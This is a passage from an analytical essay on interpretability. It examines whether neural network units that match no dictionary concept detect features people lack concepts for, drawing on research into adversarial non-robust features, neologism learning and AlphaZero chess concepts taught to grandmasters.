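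If units go unmatched only because the dictionary lacks words, the human ratings suggest a lower limit on the share that a larger dictionary would leave unmatched. People had no accepted description for 62 of the 256 units in the last layer, or 24%. This is within the 20 to 30% from the CLIP-Dissect study, although the networks and tests differ. The limit is uncertain. A rater who saw fifteen patches from a high-low frequency detector, such as feathers, a microphone grille and a watermark, might well have found no common phrase. Schubert and colleagues needed artificial patterns and the network's weights to find one.

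## Features for which people have no concept

Schubert and colleagues eventually found a description for high-low frequency detectors, although no everyday word covers them. Other units may resist even that kind of study because they respond to something for which people have no concept. That can mean more than one thing, so I will distinguish three grades:

- A missing annotation is a concept that people have but the dictionary does not list, such as palm trees.
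- A learnable feature is one for which people have no concept yet but could acquire one, from examples or a good explanation.
- An alien feature is one that people could never grasp, however long anyone taught them.

Only learnable and alien features are nonhuman. A feature's grade also depends on the observer and the time. In the earlier example of a network part that tracks entropy, an observer who knows little thermodynamics has no concept for it but would learn one in a physics course. High-low frequency detectors were arguably learnable features until 2021 and are now missing annotations.

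### Alien concepts and explanatory optimism

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) provides a notation that fits these grades. C_M is the set of concepts that a machine has, and C_H is the set that people have. C_M \ C_H contains the concepts that the machine has and people lack. Some of these are alien concepts, which form the smaller set C_A. If D is the dictionary, a small part of C_H, each grade corresponds to a different region of these sets.

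| Grade | Where the concept lies |
|---|---|
| Listed concept | in C_M and D |
| Missing annotation | in C_M and C_H, but not in D |
| Learnable feature | in C_M \ C_H, but not in C_A |
| Alien feature | in C_A |

Network dissection tests only for membership of D, so a failed match cannot separate the last three rows.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe alien concepts both as incomprehensible to people and as "effectively untranslatable" into human terms, but a concept can be untranslatable without being incomprehensible. Words cannot convey the smell of coffee to someone who has never smelled it, but that person can learn it by smelling coffee once. People might likewise be able to learn a feature from examples even if nobody could describe it. Here, only incomprehensible features count as alien.

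Ayonrinde and Jaburi's central conjecture, the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, is in its strong version that people can understand everything important for the behaviour of an intelligence within some "explanatory complexity class". In the weak version, they can understand most of it. People may take as long as they need and use memory aids, tools and good explanations. Ayonrinde and Jaburi don't argue that either version is true, and they leave the complexity class to be defined in later work. They do argue that research into the internal mechanisms of networks would be intractable if even the weak version were false, which is a reason to hope the conjecture is true but isn't evidence for it.

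Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare the conjecture to the principle that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. This comparison doesn't support the conjecture well enough, because a person with a pencil and enough time could calculate a unit's activation for any photograph by multiplying and adding, and still not know what the unit responds to. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves hold that an explanation must compress what it explains, which such a calculation doesn't do.

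The conjecture also covers only what matters for the network's behaviour. A unit beyond human understanding would count against it only if the unit were also important to the network's answers. Even the strong version is compatible with such a unit if removing it changes nothing.

### New words for machine concepts

If a network has learnable features, people will need a way to refer to them. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose coining new words. They start from the premise that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to share a concept, so a familiar word leads researchers to overestimate the similarity. Their example is OpenAI's "sentiment neuron", a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative. A new label such as "sentiment_M" would remind researchers that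 the machine's category probably differs from the human one in ways they have yet to discover.

Hewitt and colleagues argue that a useful new word is neither so specific that it hardly ever applies nor so general that it is uninformative, and that it can combine with other words. The concept also has to lie just beyond what the learner already understands. They accept that a long enough description in existing words might express anything, but point out that language would be very clumsy if people had to describe a house every time instead of saying "house". A concept that a long description can convey is not alien, so their argument is mainly about convenience. They also note that having a word for something doesn't mean understanding it.

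In one set of experiments, researchers added new words to a language model's vocabulary and trained only the list of numbers that represents each word. One word was meant to capture what Gemma, an open language model from Google, rates as a good answer. Gemma scored several of its own answers to each question, and the researchers trained the word on the contrast between the best and the worst. They then asked Gemma for "extremely good" and "extremely not good" responses, with the new word in place of "good". Gemma gave the first group an average score of 3.8 out of 5 and the second 3.2. This modest difference shows that the word steers the model in the intended direction, but not that any person learned the concept it represents.

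Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*. They trained words for seven properties of answers, such as being short, flattering or wrong, on 700 questions and tested them on 100 new ones. The words closed an average of 92% of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples. Six closed at least 95%, but the word for long answers closed only 36%. The researchers then asked the model what each word meant and replaced the word in the prompt with the model's description. Full descriptions closed an average of 83% of the gap, while the best single-word synonyms closed 39%.

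Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for the word that produced one-sentence answers. The synonym makes little sense to a person, but asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8 and Gemini 2.5 Flash's median from 37 to 4. The researchers call such words machine-only synonyms. This example suggests a risk in automatic labelling, because if one model describes a unit and a similar model checks the description, it may pass even though it would mislead a human reader. The example doesn't reveal a nonhuman feature, since brevity is an ordinary human concept.

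People chose nearly all the concepts in this study, so it mostly tests whether machines can learn human concepts. The closest thing to a machine concept was a word for answers to which a stronger model assigns higher probability. The word worked in 67% of cases, compared with 28% when the prompt contained examples instead. Nobody tested whether people could learn to recognise such answers. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) also focuses on controlling models. There is therefore evidence that the proposal helps steer models, but little that it helps teach people.

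### Image patterns that people do not see

Better evidence for nonhuman features comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give the wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these errors often arise because the network relies on patterns that predict the right answer but that people don't perceive.

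They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. For two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[*y* · *f*(*x*)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this still holds after the most harmful change δ from a permitted set Δ, here the changes too small to notice:

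E[min over δ in Δ of *y* · *f*(*x* + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose a feature averages 0.3 for dogs and −0.3 for cats, so its usefulness is 0.3. If an invisible change can shift its value by at most 0.1, its worst-case usefulness is 0.2 and the feature is robust. If an invisible change can shift it by up to 0.5, its worst-case usefulness is −0.2. The feature then indicates the wrong class on average, so it is useful but non-robust.

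Ilyas and colleagues tested whether networks can learn from non-robust features alone by building training sets that look mislabelled. They picked a different target class for each image, altered the image imperceptibly until a standard network assigned it to that class, and then labelled it with that class. A photograph that still looks like a frog to people might now be labelled "ship". In one version, they picked the target at random. In the other, they used the same target for every image in a class, so all frog images might be labelled "ship". They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

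| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed targets | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The result for fixed targets is more surprising, because a network that had learned what frogs look like would label frogs in the test images as ships. The network must have learned something else in the altered images that also occurs in ordinary images of ships.

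Different networks also seem to learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on a dataset of this kind, built with a ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50. This fits their view that the patterns are properties of the data rather than accidents of one network's weights.

Several replies narrow the claim. In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) suggested that the altered images might contain faint traces of features that people do see. He found that such features could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in the version with random targets. The objection is weaker for the version with fixed targets, where the clearly visible features point to the wrong answer.

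Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial examples that reflect a flaw in one classifier rather than a pattern in the data. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this, since their argument requires only that some adversarial examples rely on useful features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes examples that rely on useful features from those that reflect flaws in a classifier, which it calls adversarial bugs. A unit's strong response to an invisible change is therefore not enough to show that it has a nonhuman feature, because the pattern must also help to classify ordinary images.

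*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes the usefulness of non-robust features, arguing that if they were as useful as natural features, networks should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust features are small parts of things people know, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than statistical quirks of the data set. If so, people could describe some of these features in ordinary terms, and miss them only because the changes to the image are so slight.

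Ilyas and colleagues call non-robust features "incomprehensible to humans", but their experiments show only that people don't notice them. A slight change in fine texture may be invisible in a photograph but easy to describe once measured or magnified. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues credit replies to their work with helping to visualise some useful non-robust features, which suggests that people can learn at least those.

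Similarly, networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which eye doctors cannot do better than chance. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* cites a network trained on about 1.8 million images that reached a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper's own main aim was to use a trained network to locate the differences between the sexes. Such patterns are good candidates for learnable features, since nobody perceives them at first but researchers can look for them.

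### Chess concepts that grandmasters learned

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) ran the only study here that tried to teach people a network's features. They used AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. It combines a network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* had already reported that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the program's activations, although AlphaZero was not trained on human games. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero does not share with human players.

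They define a concept as a unit of knowledge, meaning something useful for a task, free of irrelevant detail, and teachable to someone else. They represented each concept by a direction *v* in one of the network's layers. To find one, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose in a position with lines that it rejected, and required

*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*

where *z*⁺ and *z*⁻ are the layer's activations along the chosen and rejected lines. Of the directions that satisfied this, they took the one with the smallest total weight, so that few units took part. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed on the best move.

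The team then applied two filters. To test whether a concept could be taught, they took an earlier version of AlphaZero that picked the right move in fewer than 20% of the relevant positions, trained it on examples of the concept, and compared its performance on new examples with that of a version trained on random positions. This removed 97.6% of the concepts. To test for novelty, they checked whether patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games could reconstruct a concept's direction better than those in human games, using 17,184 positions from each. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving less than 2% of the original set.

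The concepts that failed the first filter aren't necessarily alien to people, because the search produces many directions that fit only one position or correspond to something already known. The second filter compares AlphaZero with human games rather than human knowledge, so it could wrongly count an idea as novel when strong players understand it but rarely get to use it.

Four leading grandmasters then each tried to solve puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages and the total number of puzzles.

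| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 52 (46%) |

An improvement this large would rarely happen by luck, but the study has no control group. The grandmasters may have learned something general about AlphaZero's style, or the second set of puzzles may have been easier. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty varied. They had separated these effects for the network student by also training it on random positions. A similar comparison with people, in which they studied solutions unrelated to the concepts tested, would have made the result much stronger.

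The examples suggest the concepts were fairly close to human ones. In one puzzle, the grandmaster placed a bishop on its natural square at once. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke an enemy pawn into advancing, then retreated to the same square. The advanced pawn exposes the enemy king and makes a later queen sacrifice work. Human players know how to provoke weaknesses, but Schut and colleagues think planning the sacrifice around one may be new. They suspect AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant in a position, for example by giving less weight to material and more to space. If so, the discoveries would be closer to new combinations of listed concepts than to wholly new concepts.

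The teaching failed for another concept. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but chose a different move in a new puzzle afterwards. The concept may be inherently difficult, or four examples may be too few. The team kept only concepts that they could teach to another network, so the study is poorly designed to find features that are too alien to learn.

Ilyas and colleagues studied whole networks, and their features are functions of the image that no single unit has to compute. Schut and colleagues studied directions that could combine several units. Both lines of research make it more plausible that networks have features for which people have no concept, but neither started from unmatched units or showed that those units carry such features.

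### From "no match" to "nonhuman feature"

Getting from a failed match to a nonhuman feature takes several further premises, and each of the rival readings denies one of them.

| Premise | Reading that denies it | Reason for the denial |
|---|---|---|
| The low score shows that the unit detects no listed concept | Artefact of the scoring rule | A perfect detector for something very large or very small also scores low |
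| The unit responds consistently to something that the network uses | Noise | The preference may be accidental, or later layers may ignore it |
| That something is a single feature | Polysemanticity | The unit may take part in several features, each spread over many units |
| No combination of listed concepts describes the feature | Compositional explanation | The unit may detect sports fields, or water that is not blue |
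| People have no concept for it outside the dictionary | Missing annotation | Nobody listed palm trees |

If all five premises hold, the unit has a nonhuman feature. Calling the feature alien requires one more premise, that people could not learn it. The grandmasters' results are a reason to doubt this premise in general, but they don't show whether people could learn a particular unit's feature.

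Network dissection does not establish any of the five premises. The last is the hardest to support because it is a claim about everything people know. People had no accepted description for 62 AlexNet units, which suggests a rough upper limit on how many units satisfy that premise, since some of the 62 are probably noise or mixtures.

That estimate assumes, however, that a unit with an accepted description does not respond to a nonhuman feature. Non-robust features make this doubtful because, by definition, they predict human labels. A unit that responded to a pattern invisible to people and found mostly on dogs would be most active on dogs. It could score well above 0.04 for "dog", and raters would accept "dogs" as its description. Nonhuman features may therefore be as common among matched units as among unmatched ones.

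Researchers could look for such units by changing photographs imperceptibly and recording the activations. If a "dog" unit stopped activating while the picture still showed a dog, the unit would not be responding to what people see as a dog. But the change might only exploit a flaw in that unit, as with Nakkiran's examples. To rule this out, researchers could check whether the pattern they removed also helps other networks recognise dogs in ordinary photographs.

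### One unfamiliar category or several familiar ones

The premise that a unit carries a single feature is hard to check, because a polysemantic unit, such as the ResNet-50 unit for lipstick and wild boars, could look exactly like a unit with one nonhuman feature. If the unit detects a property that lipstick and wild boars share but people have never singled out, then it detects one category, and lipstick and wild boars are just familiar examples of it. The vertical-rails unit is a milder case. Its formula also listed unrelated objects, but people could find the common property by looking.

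Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three criteria for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information, and altering the activations must be able to make the network treat an input without the property as if it had it. None of these requires the property to have a name, but a researcher has to be able to say which images have it. That is in dispute for lipstick and boars, so the tests need some evidence that doesn't depend on a human description.

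A unit's inputs give some evidence of whether it represents one feature or two. If lipstick and boars activate it through different earlier units, this favours two features, and methods that split a unit by its circuits use this kind of evidence. But a network may recognise a single thing by several routes. For example, it could detect the front and the back of a chair with separate units and combine them later. Shared inputs would favour a single feature, unless the earlier units were already mixtures themselves.

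We may learn more from how later layers use the unit. Suppose unit A has an activation of 1 for both lipstick and boars, unit B only for lipstick, and unit C only for boars. A later unit that computes A + B − 1 gives 1 for lipstick and 0 for boars, and one that computes A + C − 1 does the reverse. If every later unit that depends on A combines it with others in this way, the network treats lipstick and boars as different things that happen to share a unit. If some later units use A without separating the two, the network treats them as one category, at least for that purpose. Layers have many such connections, so some later units will probably separate the two and others won't.

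A third kind of evidence is whether the same pairing appears in separately trained networks. If lipstick and boars shared a unit by accident, another network should pair lipstick with something else, so finding the same odd pair in several networks would suggest that something in the images connects the two. But lipstick and boars almost never appear together, so sharing a unit would cause very little interference, and this might lead several networks to the same pairing even if the two have no common property.

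The most direct test would be to see whether knowledge of one half of the supposed category carries over to the other. Photographs of lipstick vary in how strongly they activate the unit, and so do photographs of boars. Researchers could show people only the lipstick photographs, sorted by activation, and then ask which of two boar photographs activates the unit more. Someone guessing would be right half the time on average, and would get at least 60 out of 100 answers right about 3% of the time. Researchers could also train a separate network on the same lipstick photographs and give it the same test.

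| Network learner predicts the boars | People predict the boars | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | One category, which people can learn |
| Yes | No | One category, which people have not learned |
| No | No | Two features, or no consistent preference |

The lipstick and boar photographs would need similar ranges of brightness, contrast and object size. Otherwise, a learner could succeed by noticing something trivial that affects every unit. The network learner should also be trained on different images from the original network, or it might succeed only because it has the same mixed unit. None of the studies described here ran such a test.

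A test that the network passes and people fail would be the best available evidence that an unmatched unit has a nonhuman feature, but it would not prove that the feature is alien. Schut and colleagues gave grandmasters limited time and only a few examples, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture allows people as much time and help as they need. People who fail after an hour might succeed after a year or with a better teacher, so an experiment can show that people can learn a feature but never that they can't.
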